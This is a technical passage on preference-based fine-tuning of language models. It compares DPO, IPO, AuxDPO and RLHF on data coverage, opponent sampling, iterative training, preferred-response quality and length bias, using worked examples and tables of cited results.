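How often each pair appears doesn't affect the policy DPO learns if there are unlimited correct labels, the policy can represent any distribution, and the comparisons link every response. Gopalan and colleagues show that frequency does matter when the policy is too simple. DPO then minimizes the average mismatch between the true preference probabilities and the policy's own, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons, so pairs that appear often have more influence on the learned policy.

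The table covers different mixes of comparisons in the earlier one-parameter example, again with β = 1. The best, middle and worst responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the policy gives them weights exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. The policy equals the reference when θ = 0.

| Comparisons | Probability of best response | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all middle against worst | 9% | 0.85 | 0.27 |
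| One best against middle for every two middle against worst | 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of those two | 40% | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | 48% | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Almost all best against middle | 51% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 67% | 1.42 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the two kinds of comparison push θ equally in opposite directions, so training has no effect. The policies in the first and last rows have the same KL divergence, but one is worse than the reference and the other is the best available.

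RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model can give each response its own score, so any mix of comparisons that links all three responses leads to the same rewards. A reward model too simple to represent the true scores could only approximate them, and its approximation would also depend on the comparison counts.

Gopalan and colleagues' proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response. To keep δ from accounting for the whole reward, they multiply each response's log-probability gradient at the reference by that response's δ and require the products to average to zero over the reference's responses. δ can then account only for the parts of the reward that wouldn't change RLHF's first step away from the reference.

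In the example, the constraint makes δ the same for the best and middle responses, and δ can be 0 for the worst. Matching the rewards requires −θ + δ = 2 and θ + δ = 1, so δ = 1.5 and θ = −0.5 regardless of the counts. These values give an average reward of 1.20. RLHF reaches 1.42 because its exact optimum is near θ = −1. The two methods agree only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

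The constraint is harder to apply to a language model. A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so if the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues instead use a penalty computed on each batch and keep δ away from zero, so the method's gains come from this looser version. The gains were smaller when the training data resembled the test. After training on part of MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.0% of questions correctly with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with about 12 points after training on UltraFeedback.

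The shape of the loss also affects how much harm thin coverage does. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound the forward KL from the best attainable policy to the trained one by

√(s/c) + √(Cs/c) + exp(R) · Cs/(2c).

Here s is how far the training loss lies above its minimum, C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses, c is the curvature of the loss, and R is the limit on the log-ratio gaps. A small c or a large R magnifies the effect of poor coverage. DPO's loss flattens as the gaps grow, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

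Agarwal and colleagues compared the two losses on the TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter model. DPO's quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's stayed near its peak. At the end of training, the average gap was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The loss's curvature, measured with respect to the product of β and the gap, was 0.0007 for DPO and 2 for IPO. The bound is extremely large at R = 73, which can explain why DPO has no guarantee here but can't predict when it will fail. Some of the difference in gaps comes from the choice of β, which was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. Agarwal and colleagues did not report KL from the reference.

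IPO also depends on which responses appear in the data, even when the policy can represent any distribution, because its reward for a response is the probability of beating an opponent drawn from the data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that changing the opponents can change the ranking. For example, suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If 80% of opponents are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, B's reward is 0.86 and A's is 0.59. If only 10% are C, A's reward is slightly higher than B's, at 0.53 to 0.52.

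Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponents doesn't change how IPO ranks responses, but it does change the size of the gaps between them. Take two good responses with rewards of 2 and 1 and a bad one with a reward of −4. Both good responses beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so their IPO rewards differ by only 0.004 when it is the opponent. Against an even mix of the two good responses, their IPO rewards differ by 0.23. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap between them is 0.04 with the bad opponent and 2.3 with the mix. Better opponents therefore make IPO's policy more concentrated at the same β.

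This matters when developers train in rounds, with each round's policy supplying the responses, and perhaps the reference, for the next. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the reference follows the current policy. If training converges under the update rule that Chen and colleagues study, the final policy is the original reference reweighted by exp(reward/(β(1 − ρ))). With ρ = 0.9, the penalty for departing from the original reference is as weak as if β were ten times smaller. With ρ = 1 and a consistent ranking, the policy ends up giving a single response.

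If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle over repeated rounds. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and all the data are on-policy. The policy then keeps circling if β is below about 0.12 with a fixed reference, or below about 0.26 with ρ = 0.9. Chen and colleagues saw both collapse and cycling when they simulated the rounds with preferences built from ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset. For each comparison they chose a quality at random, such as helpfulness or correctness, which creates some of the cycles. Their simulations used four responses per prompt and no language model. They also find similar behaviour for DPO in theory. In RLHF, a reference that follows the policy would weaken the KL penalty in the same way, although they didn't test this.

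### Better preferred responses or a sharper contrast

A preference pair can be informative because its preferred response is very good or because its two responses differ a lot. Developers tend to get both at once, since picking the best and worst of many samples improves the preferred response and widens the difference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the two effects. It uses a reward model to score UltraFeedback responses, builds six datasets from them, and trains the Tülu 3 model on each. The first two rows of the table share preferred responses, as do the next two.

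| Mean score of preferred response | Mean difference within the pair | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Greatly increasing the contrast while keeping the preferred responses fixed added only about 1 point, whereas improving the preferred responses with the contrast still near 3.5 added almost 9. Scores on other benchmarks varied less. For example, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged from 61.9% to 64.9%.

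The distributions of preferred and rejected responses must still differ. If they are identical, they cancel in the formula for separate sources, and the policy stays at the reference. When one strong policy wrote both responses in every pair, the preferred responses were good but barely differed from the rejected ones, which may be why Tang and colleagues gained so little.

The formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* allows a policy to become much better than its preferred responses, although the paper also argues that this can't be expected. Suppose the reference answers 40% of questions correctly, the preferred source 20% and the rejected source 5%. At β = 1, DPO's optimum answers 76% correctly, because DPO reweights the reference's answers by the ratio of the two sources' probabilities. This is the idea behind the delta learning hypothesis of 2025, which holds that pairs of weak responses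 can improve a stronger model if one is reliably better than the other.

But the policy also extends every other difference between the sources, so results with the poorest pairs are mixed. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* paired its second-worst responses with its worst ones, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts still rose from 12.7% to 25.8%. On prompts from Open Assistant, another public dataset, the same pairing lowered accuracy at following precise instructions from 74.3% to 66.5%.

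In principle, RLHF should depend less than DPO on good preferred responses, because its policy generates its own responses and needs only a reward model that can rank them. There is little evidence for this. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the best of five preference datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points under both DPO and PPO. PPO was therefore no less sensitive to the choice of dataset, though the datasets differ in many ways besides the quality of their preferred responses.

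Developers also use pairs to fix particular faults, and for this purpose the difference between the two responses matters more than their general quality. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025), a report on a compact reasoning model, describes running DPO on 23,000 pairs after supervised fine-tuning. In 20,000 of them, the rejected responses came from the fine-tuned model, and the selection rules favoured its longer outputs. The preferred responses came from prompts with less repetition. People picked the remaining 3,000 pairs to correct badly formatted reasoning and redundant text.

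### Length and other irrelevant features

People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, partly because longer answers contain more and partly out of habit. Suppose judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it has 100 more tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the extra length adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the reward. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's is then about 58 times as large under the optimal policy as under the reference. At β = 0.05, it is about 3,300 times as large.

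RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model learns the same bias, so removing the reward model neither causes the problem nor fixes it. An RLHF developer does have the advantage of seeing the answers get longer during training.

In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed a direct correction. They subtract α per token from the reward, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(β · log-ratio gap + α · (length of preferred − length of rejected)).

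When the preferred response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy needs a smaller gap. In the example, α = 0.004 cancels the bias exactly. Agarwal and colleagues show that the method amounts to DPO with a reference adjusted for length, although the formula in their overview has the opposite sign, so a positive α would favour longer answers.

A single α penalizes every extra token equally, including those that improve the answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead uses features such as length to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Its method, FA-DPO, was more accurate than DPO, SimPO, cDPO and rDPO when the errors depended on such features. DPO and SimPO lost the most accuracy. However, the experimenters created the errors themselves, using a pattern of the kind FA-DPO can learn. On real data, a developer would first have to know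 which features mislead the labelers.

The pairs in *Holistic Capability Preservation* discourage length by making long outputs more common among the rejected responses. This suits a model that repeats itself, but a small β amplifies this bias too. If length is the only consistent difference between rejected and preferred responses, the policy learns to shorten even the answers that need the space.

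A tighter KL limit does not reliably prevent either bias. Favouring the longer half of the reference's answers requires a KL divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the β sweep by Rafailov and colleagues, the policies closest to the reference had the implicit rewards that depended most on length.
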